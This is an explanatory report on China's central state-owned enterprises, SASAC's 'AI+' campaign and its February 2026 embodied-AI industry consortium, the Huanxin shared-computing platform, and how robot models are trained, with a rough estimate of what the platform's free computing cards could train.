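# China's central state-owned enterprises and their AI industry consortium

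## Central state-owned enterprises, their regulator and embodied AI

China's central government owns about a hundred very large companies, known as central state-owned enterprises (central SOEs), including the operators of the national power grids, the biggest oil producers and the main telecom carriers. In February 2026, central SOEs formed an industry consortium with private companies, universities and research institutes to work on embodied AI, which is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission of the State Council (SASAC) guided them. SASAC supervises the central SOEs and also acts as their owner on behalf of the State Council, China's cabinet, so it can make requests of them that an ordinary industry ministry cannot.

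### The firms

A central SOE is a state-owned enterprise that the central government oversees through SASAC. Similar local commissions oversee companies owned by provinces and cities. The label also excludes some companies that the central government owns. Xie (2026), in *Lead by Example to Promote Sustainability*, a set of slides from SASAC's international bureau, counted 100 central SOEs in 26 industries in April 2026, excluding rail, post, tobacco, banks and insurers. The number rose to 101 on 2 December 2026 with a new group for specialty chemicals, according to 东方财富网's *中国特种化工集团组建 央企数量增至101家* (2026). The number changes often because SASAC keeps merging firms and carving out new ones. Earlier in 2026, it combined the oil company Sinopec with the main supplier of aviation fuel and set up a national data company.

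Xie puts 70% of the firms' assets in heavy industry: coal, oil and petrochemicals, metals, building materials and power generation. All three national telecom operators (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) are central SOEs, as are the two big grid companies, and others make cars, trains, aircraft and weapons. Central SOEs had combined assets of 99.3 trillion yuan, roughly $14 trillion, at the end of August 2026, according to the Xinhua reporters 戴 and 赵 (2026) in *推动中央企业高质量发展*. They made 2.5 trillion yuan in profit in 2025 and spent 1.1 trillion on research and development, according to SASAC figures in Zhong (2026), *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push*. State Grid alone plans up to 4 trillion yuan of fixed investment between 2026 and 2030.

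Central state-owned enterprises are attractive customers for robot makers. Those that run substations, mines or car plants also have real jobs for robots to attempt and places to record the attempts, both of which are hard to buy.

### What SASAC can make them do

SASAC dates from 2003, as do its *Interim Regulations on Supervision and Management*, which define its role. Under these regulations, it "performs the responsibilities of investor" for the State Council, so in practice it behaves like a controlling shareholder. It appoints and removes executives, signs performance contracts with them, evaluates them every year and at the end of their term, and sets their pay by the results. It also decides on mergers, capital increases, bond issues and sales of state shares, though a sale that might end state control also needs the government's approval. The regulations require SASAC to respect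 the firms' operational autonomy, so managers formally remain in charge of everyday purchasing.

SASAC's power of appointment is limited. Its *Interim Regulations* allow the State Council to make other arrangements, and the Communist Party's leadership itself chooses the heads of some of the most important firms. *Eldest Sons of the Republic*, a study of state-firm executives, found that the Party uses the top tier of these executives as a talent pool for Party and government posts. The chairman of a large central SOE may therefore depend on the Party for the next job, even if SASAC decides the annual bonus.

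Performance assessment is probably the more useful tool for something like AI. *Central SOEs make strides in AI and quantum tech* (Ren, 2026) reports that SASAC's chairman said in March 2026 that the commission now tailors 76% of annual performance indicators to the individual firm, under a policy of "one enterprise, one policy". SASAC can therefore give a telecom carrier a target for computing capacity and a coal miner a target for automating a coal face, rather than grading both on the same few ratios. It can also leave robots out of the assessment of a firm that has no use for them. The chairman did not say which firms, if any, have targets of this kind. Xie describes how SASAC penalizes firms that miss their climate targets. A firm that misses them or fakes its data loses performance points, and SASAC cuts the bonuses of its board chairman and chief executive.

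SASAC also steers the firms' investment. It wants state capital concentrated in national security, the basic industries of the economy, public services, emergency capacity and emerging industries, with more than 88% of sales revenue coming from 20 key industry categories. Ren puts the firms' investment in strategic emerging industries over the previous three years at 7.4 trillion yuan, or 42% of their total. The commission's plan for central SOEs for 2026–30 contains 106 industry development actions. *央企“十五五”重头戏详解* (祝, 2026) reports that the plan plays down revenue and other measures of size in favour of value added. That ought to help projects that bring in little revenue early on, though a robot trial that adds no value for five years would still do badly on that measure.

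China's State Council appointed Zhang Yuzhuo, the chairman who announced the tailored targets, in February 2023, and he was still in charge when the consortium formed. On 30 June 2026 the Party leadership replaced him as SASAC's Party secretary with Cheng Fubo, and Zhang moved to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, according to 新京报's *中央决定：程福波任国务院国资委党委书记* (2026). The State Council made Cheng director three days later, and he held both posts in December 2026. Caixin's *China Names Aerospace Veteran Party Chief of State-Assets Regulator* (2026) describes him as a longtime aerospace and defence executive. He previously chaired the aircraft maker AVIC and, before that, the arms maker Norinco, which now leads a separate SASAC-guided consortium for robot technology.

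### The "AI+" special action

The consortium grew out of SASAC's "AI+" special action, a campaign that began in 2024 and aims to make central SOEs develop and use AI. At a meeting early in the campaign, ten of the firms signed a pledge to open "application scenarios" to outsiders, according to China Policy's *SASAC advancing SOE development of AI*. "Scenario", a common term in Chinese AI policy, means a specific real task or site where a technology is to be used, such as inspecting a power line. SASAC also asked the firms for more computing centres, for industrial datasets that combine several types of data, and for AI in their traditional lines of business.

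AI has remained a high priority for SASAC. 祝 noted that the regulator's first special-topic meeting of the year has dealt with the "AI+" action for three years running. Geopolitechs' *Central SOEs Must Lead the Way in Developing AI* describes an AI course that SASAC ran for leaders of central SOEs, with separate sessions for chief executives, technology heads and training managers.

SASAC has preferred to measure progress by the number of scenarios. It reported nearly 1,000 across 16 industries in December 2025 (刘, *2026年,中央企业将更好催生新质生产力*) and more than 1,000 a month later. The count is hard to interpret because it presumably gives every scenario equal weight. Zhong's examples include fault prediction at China Southern Power Grid, which may run all day across a large network, and robots on the factory floors of state carmakers, which are pilots. By September 2026 SASAC had published a list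 of 100 benchmark scenarios in 20 industry categories, chosen for their strategic value, perhaps because the total was no longer very informative.

At a news conference on 28 January 2026, Pang Xiaogang, a vice-chairman of SASAC, promised a dedicated AI strategy for the 15th Five-Year Plan period, 2026 to 2030. Zhong also reports that Pang listed embodied intelligence, including humanoid and industrial robots, among the priority areas for the next phase, and said the government would support central SOEs in setting up "AI Plus" industrial communities. The consortium followed within weeks. The plan SASAC had issued by late September was the general one for central SOEs, with AI as one strand, and SASAC's planning chief was by then promising more industrial communities, mainly in manufacturing and other industry, as 戴 and 赵 reported.

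English-language state media often call SASAC's campaign "AI Plus", which is also the name of a national initiative. The State Council issued its guideline on the national initiative in August 2025, more than a year after SASAC's campaign began. The names are easier to tell apart in Chinese, because SASAC writes "AI+" in Latin letters while the State Council uses the Chinese word for artificial intelligence. The national initiative covers science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. According to China Daily's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), it aims for new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

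The national initiative and SASAC's campaign overlap. 第一财经's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026) reported that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, said in November 2026 that the national initiative would turn first to dangerous and dirty work such as mining, work at height and disaster relief. Central SOEs do a great deal of that work. The State Council's guideline applies to the whole country, including private companies, but mostly sets a direction. SASAC's campaign reaches only about a hundred groups, but SASAC has more leverage over them because it has a say in what their executives earn.

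### Embodied AI

The Chinese researchers Lu Cewu and Wang He define embodied intelligence as "an intelligent system that perceives and acts based on the physical body" and that works out what to do by interacting with its surroundings. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition and illustrates it with a car factory. The usual factory robot stands in one place and repeats one task, whereas an embodied one would move along the line, build a sports car and then a light truck, and adjust to changes. The term also covers drones and self-driving cars, and some Chinese authors extend it to simulated bodies in virtual environments.

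Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in images and words and outputs movements. Suppose someone types "put the red fuse in the tray" to a robot arm at a bench. The network cuts each camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It also turns the words of the instruction, and usually the current angles of the robot's joints, into lists of numbers. It then processes all the lists together, which links the numbers for "red fuse" to the patches where the fuse appears. Developers usually build this part from a model that has already learned from captioned web images what fuses and trays look like.

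The final stage determines how far the hand should travel in each direction, how much it should turn and whether the gripper should close. One common design divides each of these quantities into 256 steps and picks a step much as a language model picks its next word. Another generates continuous motion, a short stretch at a time. Ordinary control software converts the result into motor commands, the arm moves a little, the cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats, often several times a second. This takes a lot of computing. Hannas and colleagues mention a robot centre in Chengdu that uses a series of small models instead, so that its humanoid can reason on board.

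Robot training data is scarce, in China as elsewhere. To learn the final stage, the network needs examples that pair the picture and the instruction with the right movement. Text from the web already contains the answers a language model needs, since the next word on any page shows which word should come next. A web video of an electrician shows the hand, but not the joint angles, the force of the grip or the commands that would make a particular robot do the same, and a robot's arm has different proportions from a person's anyway. So people have to make the data. Typically an operator repeatedly steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer logs the images, joint positions and commands together, and the network learns to predict the operator's command at each moment. An hour of such data takes at least an hour of a person's time and a robot's. Simulation and footage of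 human hands add to the supply, but friction, cables and soft objects are difficult to simulate well. A state firm that lets developers record on its assembly line is therefore giving them data they would struggle to get otherwise.

Hannas and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in December 2025, write that China treats embodiment as a critical pathway to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with the same cognitive abilities as a human. Western labs mostly pursue AGI by enlarging language models. China, in their account, expects a machine that learns from the world itself to understand it better than one that learns from descriptions, and also expects economic returns along the way.

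They base their case on a chronology of official documents and events between May 2023 and October 2025, public statements by leading scientists, a survey of research centres in nine cities, and a count of academic papers. The scientists' statements are the most direct support. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University wrote an article titled "Embodied Intelligence Drives the Realization of AGI", and Lu and Wang call large models' lack of physical interaction a bottleneck on the way to AGI. The number of papers rose from the second quarter of 2023 and spiked two years later. Tsinghua contributed the most, with 43. China Unicom, a central SOE, contributed 11 and is the only company among the top 25 contributors.

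This is good evidence of attention to embodied AI, but weaker evidence that the Chinese state pursues it for the sake of AGI. Some official texts do make the link. A national grading guide from October 2024 makes AGI the highest stage for embodied systems. But the most senior entries in the chronology, the premier's work report of March 2025 and the Party plenum that October, name embodied intelligence as one of several technologies to develop, and Hannas and colleagues quote nothing about AGI from either. The research centres and papers would look much the same if China simply wanted better robots. Scientists also disagree about the role of embodiment. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, counts embodied models as one of three paths to AGI, alongside models trained on big data and emulation of the brain. Part of the argument also relies on the "limited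 reasoning ability" of language models, a complaint that quickly became outdated.

Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that the research may do little for AGI and lead only to more capable robots. SASAC would hardly consider that a failure, since in January Pang listed embodied intelligence, along with energy and power, as a field in which to apply AI.

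## The consortium formed in February 2026

SASAC held a meeting on Tuesday 10 February 2026 to push its "AI+" special action further, and the embodied AI consortium held its founding ceremony there. *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (Ren, 2026) gives the meeting's date but doesn't mention the ceremony. *The central state-owned enterprise "AI+" integrated intelligent industry community has been established* (GMT8 Press, 2026), an English version of a Chinese report of 11 February, describes the ceremony but says only that the meeting was recent. The two reports almost certainly cover the same meeting, since both describe a SASAC meeting that week on deepening the same campaign.

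Xinhua, the state news agency, followed in English on 12 February with *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026). Only the first three paragraphs of the article are about the consortium. Most of the rest covers SASAC's wider requests and the Huanxin Community, an open-source AI platform that China Mobile leads, according to China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025).

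The two accounts differ slightly on who founded the consortium. Xinhua says the central SOEs founded it under SASAC's guidance, while GMT8 Press, in rather garbled English, says SASAC created it jointly with them and their partners. Given SASAC's control over the firms, the difference may be small in practice, though it would matter more if the consortium produced nothing and someone had to be held responsible.

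### The name

GMT8 Press calls the body the central enterprise "AI+" embodied intelligent industry community, evidently a translation of 央企“AI+”具身智能产业共同体. Here 央企 is short for "central SOE", 具身智能 means "embodied intelligence" and 产业共同体 means "industry community". The word for community, 共同体, suggests common interests, and also appears in the Chinese name of the old European Community and in the Party's slogan about a "community with a shared future for mankind". Xinhua's word, "consortium", suggests a tighter arrangement, with named partners and an agreement between them, but nobody has shown that this body has either.

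SASAC also calls other groups "industry communities". Four data industry communities, for energy, transport, low-carbon development and finance, had gathered more than 1,000 high-quality datasets by late September, according to *央企“AI+”专项行动落地百个标杆场景* (陈, 2026).

An innovation consortium (创新联合体) is a different kind of body, although English reports often use "consortium" for both. In an innovation consortium, a central SOE leads other organisations on assigned research tasks. SASAC has set up 32 since 2019 under 27 lead firms, according to 刘园园 (2026), in *新一批央企创新联合体成立*. In November 2026, 42 companies and institutions, including the robot makers Unitree and UBTech, started a "general embodied brain" innovation consortium, which 钛媒体's *通用具身大脑产业创新联合体正式启动* (2026) does not connect with SASAC.

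Some English coverage also obscured the consortium's focus on embodied AI, such as robots. GMT8 Press's headline translates the Chinese word for "embodied" as "integrated intelligent", although the article's text gets it right. Ren writes that SASAC wants firms to build an "AI+" industrial community but doesn't mention embodied AI. Xinhua's headline includes "embodied intelligence", but its article describes the consortium's purpose as accelerating the development of AI. Someone who saw only the GMT8 headline or Ren's article would reasonably think the consortium was a general AI alliance working mainly on language models and data centres.

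### SASAC's other requests at the meeting

Much of what SASAC asked for on 10 February would suit a general AI alliance. Ren reports that Zhang Yuzhuo, then SASAC's chairman, told central SOEs to become key providers of computing infrastructure and to spread AI through other sectors. Zhang also wanted them to use the drafting of the 2026–30 plan to identify their own advantages.

On computing, SASAC called for more "effective investment". Chinese officials use the phrase for spending that produces something useful, so it may have been a warning against half-empty data centres. SASAC also wanted firms to develop "computing plus electricity" together. That can mean building a data centre beside a wind farm and connecting it directly, or moving jobs that can wait to hours when power is cheap. Central SOEs run the telecom networks and most of the grid, so SASAC can press both industries at once.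 *MNI China Press Digest Feb 12* (Porylo) reports that Premier Li Qiang asked for better coordination of data, computing, electricity and networks at a separate State Council study session. By September, SASAC was reporting that one system for managing electricity, carbon and computing together had cut the power cost of computing by up to 30%, according to 陈. That figure is a best case, and an average would be more informative.

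SASAC asked for breakthroughs in large language models and other core technologies, and for firms to turn research samples into industrial products. It later publicised an AI model for rail equipment, built by the train maker CRRC and China Telecom. 陈 reports that the model made CRRC's production lines 15% more flexible, but does not define flexibility. It could mean faster changeovers or a greater variety of trains on one line, and the value of these improvements would be quite different.

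On open source, firms were asked to upgrade their communities and, according to Xinhua, to adopt Huanxin faster. This helps robot developers indirectly by giving them somewhere to train their models.

In the request most relevant to robots, SASAC told firms to pick scenarios that fit their main business and to aim for enough reliability for large-scale use. A grid company should therefore start with substations. Firms can easily drift from their main business. Six months later, China Mobile, a telecom carrier, exhibited one robot that brews tea in 17 steps and another that plays Chinese chess, according to *央企机器人首次集体亮相2026世界机器人大会* (黄雨祺, 2026).

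### The five priorities

GMT8 Press and Xinhua list the same five priorities in the same order, with a phrase for each. The consortium has not explained the priorities publicly or attached measures of success to them. Readers can only infer what they mean in practice from how SASAC and other agencies use the same phrases, and any tests of success are outsiders' suggestions.

SASAC was already collecting "strategic high-value" AI scenarios for a database when the consortium formed. It released a first batch of 40 in 2025, according to Economic Daily's *From “Bonsai-Style” Pilots to “Rainforest-Scale” Applications* (2025), and a second in July 2026. 陈 describes an AI scenario at the steelmaker Baowu, where AI controls a furnace from mixing the ingredients to pouring off the slag. It brings in on the order of 10 million yuan a year. The consortium's task is presumably to find jobs of similar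 value for robots and, in GMT8 Press's wording, to stage demonstrations of them.

The obstacle is that few robots have yet earned back their cost. China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* lists unproven commercial viability as one of two key barriers to embodied AI. The retailer JD.com, which has more than 3,600 warehouses, has opened its logistics operations to robot makers. But Zheng Xiaodan, who runs embodied AI at JD's retail arm, said in *具身智能进入务实新阶段* (杨洁, 郑萃颖 and 王婧涵, 2026) that the robots still need to become faster and more accurate.

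The consortium would need stricter tests than demonstrations, which can succeed without creating demand for more robots. A good model is the sample entry in *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表*, a planning form for a government campaign to train robots in real workplaces. The job is the final test of a battery pack, in which a worker plugs in and removes connectors carrying several hundred volts. The robot has to recognise the parts at least 98% of the time, place the plug within half a millimetre, finish each operation within 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time. The sample target is ten robots in use. These requirements are demanding, but a robot that just met them would still need regular help. Working without a break, it would attempt 240 operations an hour and fail two or three times, leaving somebody to fix the problem.

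**High-quality datasets.** The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, calls the lack of high-quality real-world data the main constraint on embodied AI. *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), by CAICT and two partners, also finds that new data-collection sites tend to set up similar tasks and share too little of what they record.

A consortium could help with both problems by dividing the tasks among its members and agreeing on a format. Agreeing on a format may be harder. 杨洁 and colleagues found that the industry broadly agrees that embodied AI models have not yet converged on one approach, so data recorded for this year's models may be a poor fit for next year's.

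A count of datasets has the same weakness as SASAC's count of scenarios. The number of hours of successful work, by task and robot type, would be more useful. Evidence that a company that recorded none of the data had used it to train its own robot for a job faster would be better still.

**Core technologies along the supply chain.** Chinese officials usually use "key and core technologies" to mean ones that China still has to buy from abroad. For robots, these are mostly computing technologies. *Embodied AI*, by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, finds that the humanoid sector depends on AI chips and software from the American company Nvidia, while it is quickly moving its hardware supply chain to China. Chinese firms therefore have less catching up to do in robot hardware than in the chips and software that run it. But the practitioners whom 杨洁 and colleagues interviewed still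 want hardware parts that are lighter and perform better, even as prices fall.

Under this priority, members would divide up the development of chips, joints, sensors and control software, and state firms would agree to try early versions. The simplest test is to replace the Nvidia computer in a working robot with a Chinese one, run the same job and compare success rate, speed and power use. Engineers should also count the hours spent rewriting software, because a chip that performs well but takes a year to adopt does not remove the dependence on Nvidia.

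**Coordination across the industry.** This is the vaguest of the five; GMT8 Press renders it as "collaborative creation of industry ecology". The argument for it is that one company seldom has everything a robot project needs. A robot maker may lack a factory, a factory owner may lack a model, and a university may lack both. 黄雨祺 cites unnamed industry insiders who say no single firm can provide computing, data, networks and test sites alone. The argument is sound, but China Mobile's research centre supplied the article, and China Mobile sells networks and computing.

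Jiangsu province has a more concrete version. Its embodied AI robot alliance plans to have local authorities collect tasks that need robots, post them to members and let companies compete for them (徐, 2026, *江苏省具身智能机器人产业联盟换届大会召开，成员扩容至近300家*). The February consortium could do the same with tasks from central SOEs and publish how many ended in a contract. SASAC also expects central SOEs to act as "chain leaders", each organising the suppliers around it. That may get a first robot into use quickly, but it could also tie suppliers to one customer's methods. It would be worth checking whether a second maker's robot can take over a job without rebuilding the workstation.

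**Links between industry and finance.** In GMT8 Press's phrase "enabling entities through industry-finance integration", "entities" is probably a literal translation of 实体, which here is short for the real economy, as Xinhua's version confirms. The priority could cover state firms' investment funds taking stakes in robot companies, banks lending against confirmed orders, or leasing firms renting robots to factories that do not want to own a machine that may soon be out of date. The difficulty is that a robot maker pays for hardware and data well before it has steady sales, while careful customers wait for evidence that the robot works.

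Other parts of the government are working on the same problem. *强基础、拓应用，人工智能如何打开发展新空间* (赵怡宁 and 周圆, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promised that an AI fund would draw in more finance and increase its investment. The article does not link the fund to the consortium. The amount invested would be easy to report but a poor test of success, since it rewards spending. Repeat orders from customers that own no shares in the robot maker would be a much better test, because when a state firm both funds a company and buys its robots, the company's sales partly reflect its investor's own spending.

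### What the consortium has not disclosed

The only public details are the consortium's name, a ceremony in Beijing, SASAC's role, the four types of member (central SOEs, private companies, universities and research institutes) and the five priorities. The consortium has not named a lead firm or published a list of members, a budget, its legal form, any targets or any rules on intellectual property.

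The consortium's private members are not known. Xinhua names Huawei, the chip designer Moore Threads and Unitree, but as companies that had recently joined the Huanxin Community. They may also belong to the consortium, and Unitree would be an obvious candidate, but no report lists any of them as a member. China Mobile leads Huanxin, but there is no evidence that it also leads the consortium.

Without a lead firm, it is unclear which firm's executives SASAC could rate lower if the work stalled. The consortium can hold funds and sign contracts if it is a registered organisation. If it is only a list of participants, it is closer to a forum, and each project needs its own contract between particular members.

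Intellectual property may be the most serious gap. Suppose a private company's robot spends three months in a state-owned substation and a university trains a model on the recordings. The grid company might claim the data because they show its equipment, the robot maker might claim them because its machine produced them, and the university might want to publish the model. Sharing datasets is one of the consortium's priorities, so it will eventually face this problem. SASAC knows about it. In June 2026, SASAC and MIIT encouraged the small groups in their workplace-training campaign to sign agreements covering technical targets, ownership of intellectual property and the division of benefits, according to MIIT's *工信部、国资委启动2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026). The consortium may have similar private agreements.

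Comparable bodies disclose more. 徐 reports that the Jiangsu alliance has announced its membership (246 at its founding in June 2025 and nearly 300 a year later), the company in the rotating chair and a work plan. The alliance has reason to advertise because it wants local companies to join, whereas SASAC can recruit central SOEs directly. That might explain why the consortium discloses less, but it hardly explains why a private robot company should have to guess whom to approach.

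### Activity since February

Public reports up to early December 2026 do not appear to record any meeting, project, dataset or product of the consortium, although SASAC had several occasions to present one. *央企人工智能赋能实体经济进入体系化推进新阶段* (杨有宗 and 周圆, 2026) reports that SASAC released a new version of Huanxin and started a joint software project with 13 central SOEs at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. *国务院国资委发布2026央企人工智能战略性高价值场景等系列成果* (第一财经, 2026) also lists the second batch of scenarios and a set of industry datasets, which overlap with the consortium's first two priorities. Neither report mentions the consortium.

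Forty-eight central SOEs shared a stand of about 2,000 square metres at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August, according to 黄雨祺. *中央企业机器人创新联合体正式组建* (黄盛, 2026) reports that SASAC used the event to announce the Norinco-led Robot Innovation Consortium, which involves more than 100 organisations. Again, neither account mentions the February consortium, though this conference was an even more natural place for it to appear.

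SASAC still supports industry communities in general. Its Party committee said on 20 July that firms should rely on them to combine strengths and share data, according to 证券时报's *国务院国资委：要推动中央企业“AI+”专项行动走深走实 培育开放更多标志性场景*. As reported, neither that statement nor the SASAC planning chief's promise of more communities in September singled out the embodied AI community.

The silence has a few possible explanations. Members may be working together and announcing the results under their own names, which would be normal for state firms and would leave little trace of the consortium. The August body may have taken over some of the work, since it has a leader and its field is so close. Or little may have happened after the ceremony. The first explanation seems the most likely for at least some members, because central SOEs were clearly active in robotics throughout 2026. But they were active in it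 before February too, and the public record does not show what the consortium added.

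## The Huanxin Community: shared computing power, models and datasets

The Huanxin Community has published more about itself than the February consortium, and developers can use it. SASAC oversees the platform, and China Mobile builds and runs it. Twenty-four central SOEs, AI companies, research institutes and industry bodies launched it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to C114's *中国移动助力国资央企人工智能开源“焕新社区”2.0版全面升级 共筑AI开源新高地* (2026). C114 is a telecoms news site, but the article reads like a China Mobile press release.

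China Mobile said at the launch that companies of any size, universities, research bodies and individual developers could use the platform, China Daily reported. The three national telecom operators supplied the computing cards, the processor boards used to train and run AI models. Small companies and research institutes get computing power, models and datasets free, according to 祝's *涉及AI、算电碳协同，首批央企十大标志性场景发布* (2026).

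### From registration to a trained model

China Mobile's announcements list the services (allocating computing, processing data, training models, deploying them and building applications) but don't include instructions for registering or the amount of computing each user gets. Similar platforms give a fair idea of the usual steps. China Telecom's user guide to its own cloud training service, for instance, covers preparation, data tools, customising a model and deploying it, in that order.

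Suppose a small company wants a robot arm to sort fuses. It would open an account, ask for cards and choose a published model to adapt. It would then upload its remote-control recordings, remove the failed attempts and submit a training job, which might wait in a queue. The job would regularly save a copy of the model in case of a crash. The company would test the trained model on recordings it had held back from training, then load it onto the robot. It might have to rewrite some software to do this, because the robot's computer may use a different make of chip.

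Huanxin presumably has to ration its cards, as other platforms do, so the free allowance matters a lot. The National Supercomputing Internet, a separate and much larger network, gives each new user 500 gigabytes of storage and 200 card-hours, enough to run eight cards for 25 hours, according to 财讯网's promotional article *国家最大算力网络接入十万卡超智融合算力池* (2026). OpenI, another Chinese AI community, charges users in credits. During a promotion in early 2026, it warned of queues at peak times and considered requests for extra computing case by case.

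A company may also need data that a state firm will not hand over. Version 2.0 of Huanxin, released in July 2026, has a "data space" for this. According to C114, the owner authorises data to enter the space, users process the data and train models inside it, the system keeps an audit trail, and the parties split the proceeds according to value. Of SASAC's programmes, this comes closest to resolving the ownership dispute that robot recordings are likely to cause. Splitting the proceeds is the hard part. If a model is trained on recordings from both a grid company and a robot maker, somebody has to decide how much each set contributed, and China Mobile has not explained how.

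### Growth and version 2.0

The launch figures below come from China Daily and Zhu's *Telecom carriers fuel artificial intelligence boom* (2025), the February figures from Xinhua, and the version 2.0 figures from C114, 杨有宗 and 周圆.

| | July 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free domestic cards | over 2,000 | 2,200 | over 2,000 |
| Models | 284 | over 4,700 | over 20,000 |
| Datasets | 160 | 1,200 | over 3,000 |
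| Partners or participants | over 160 | no figure | over 280 |

The dataset counts may not be comparable, since the 160 at launch were general collections of text, images, video and audio, while the 3,000 are industry datasets. The number of models rose about seventyfold in a year, while the number of cards barely changed. Adding a model already published elsewhere requires little more than disk space, but cards are expensive, and only one job can use a whole card at a time.

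Xinhua also reported in February that the number of users had grown tenfold since the launch, but did not give a starting number. If the new users were as active as the old ones, each user had about a tenth as much computing power as before. But if the queues did not get longer, many of the new users were probably only downloading models, or had registered and left.

Version 2.0 upgraded or added zones for six industries: communications, security, electricity, healthcare, rail and transport. None of these zones is for robotics, although the robot maker Unitree had joined by February. The upgrade also brought a training scheme for AI staff, more support for young scientists and a new season of a contest that matches developers to state firms' tasks.

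At the same event, SASAC started a joint software project that it calls an "intelligent software factory". It did not name the 13 central SOEs in the first group. 杨有宗 and 周圆 report that the firms will pool their development staff and replace scattered pilots with a shared system, which SASAC then wants others to copy. "Intelligent software factory" probably means using AI to write and test code that builds on shared components. This could save a good deal of money, because a hundred large groups presumably write much the same purchasing and maintenance software. It also requires firms to accept code written for another firm's procedures. The number of components that a second firm had put into use would be a good measure of progress, but SASAC announced no targets.

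### What the free cards could train

China Mobile has not said which cards are in the pool. C114 mentions 13 types of computing supply, covering makers with over 90% of the market for Chinese chips. Huawei is the largest of those makers, so the pool almost certainly includes its Ascend cards. Their published speeds allow a rough estimate of the pool's total computing power.

A Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910C chips delivers 300 petaflops (300 million billion operations a second), or about 0.78 petaflops per chip, according to GitCode's *Co-build an open source ecosystem in the era of artificial intelligence*. Yang (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, reports 1,000 petaflops from 1,024 of the newer Ascend 950 cards, or about 0.98 each. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 950's is for 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the 16-bit arithmetic used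 for the 910C's.

The estimate assumes the following:

- All 2,200 cards are as fast as a 910C, which gives 1,700 petaflops, or 1.7 exaflops.
- They work as one machine for 30 days and run 95% of the time. A government list of computing research tasks, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, set both figures as a 2026 target for clusters of 10,000 cards.
- While running, they reach 35% of their published speed, because cards spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other.
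- Training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a short piece of text).
- The developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of computing.

The pool would then perform about 1.5 × 10²⁴ useful operations in the month. Training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, so the pool could train a model of about 110 billion parameters on 2.2 trillion tokens. If the cards were half as fast, the model would have nearly 80 billion parameters. Many developers now train smaller models for longer because they are cheaper to run, and with 15 trillion tokens the same month would produce a model of about 16 billion parameters.

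In practice nobody could do this, because everyone else would have to stop work for a month. The cards also come from three operators and several makers. Cards that train one model together have to exchange results constantly over very fast links, so a mixed pool spread over several sites would be far slower than the estimate.

The pool is much better suited to small models than to large ones. China's CAICT research institute finds in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that training a large foundation model takes a cluster of 10,000 cards, while a centre with hundreds of petaflops is enough to train or adapt models with tens of billions of parameters or fewer. On the assumptions above, 128 cards provide 100 petaflops, and Huanxin could lend that many to each of 17 teams at once.

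Even 128 cards would be more than enough for the company with the fuses. If it has 1,000 hours of recordings, uses five images a second at 300 tokens each, and adapts a model with 7 billion parameters, one pass through the recordings would take 128 cards just under two hours, or about 230 card-hours. The company would want several passes and would probably repeat them with different settings, so it might need a few thousand card-hours. Making the recordings, however, would occupy ten robots and ten operators for more than twelve working days. Free computing helps such a company, but data would still be its larger expense.

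### Central SOEs' own computing

Huanxin's pool is much smaller than what the state firms have built for themselves. China Mobile alone has over 107 exaflops of AI computing, with several clusters of more than 10,000 processors, 12 regional centres and 1,500 smaller sites closer to users, according to China Daily's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026). The free pool is about 1.6% of that, based on the estimate above, though the true share could be somewhat higher or lower because China Mobile does not state the precision behind its figure.

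China Mobile intends to build the country's largest AI computing network by 2028, using only domestic chips, according to MLex's *China's telecom giants step up AI-chip push as Beijing seeks tech independence* (2025). Its chairman, Chen Zhongyue, said in June 2026 that the company would concentrate on very large centres and join them with direct optical links so that it could schedule them as one system. 刘灿邦's report of the speech gives no budget. By late September, central SOEs together had six clusters of at least 10,000 domestic cards in operation, according to 李心萍's *央企将夯实重点领域技术底座* (2026). They made 2.8 trillion yuan of fixed investment in the first eight months of 2026 and put 1.2 trillion yuan into strategic emerging industries, but SASAC did not say how much of either went to computing.

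The carriers sell computing, so they have a commercial reason to keep the free pool small. Zhu reports that China Unicom introduced its own industrial computing cloud at the conference where Huanxin was launched. Offering a couple of thousand free cards may still benefit the carriers, because developers who have adapted their software to Chinese chips at no charge are more likely to rent Chinese chips later. Even a small pool could also serve one of Huanxin's stated aims, which is to get domestic chips and models into wider use.

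### Planning computing and electricity together

In February SASAC asked for joint planning of computing and electricity, and 李心萍 reports that central SOEs are running pilot projects in it. In July SASAC made the joint management of computing, electricity and carbon one of ten "landmark" scenarios that state firms would open to outsiders, according to 刘园园's *央企首批十大对外开放标志性场景公布* (2026).

The simplest method is to build where power is cheap. The Lichuan AI Computing Center, in the mountains of Hubei province, has hydropower nearby and a cool climate that reduces the need for air conditioning, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). Distance matters little for training, since a job can run anywhere once the data has arrived. It is a bigger problem for a robot that must check with a remote computer several times a second for its next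 movement.

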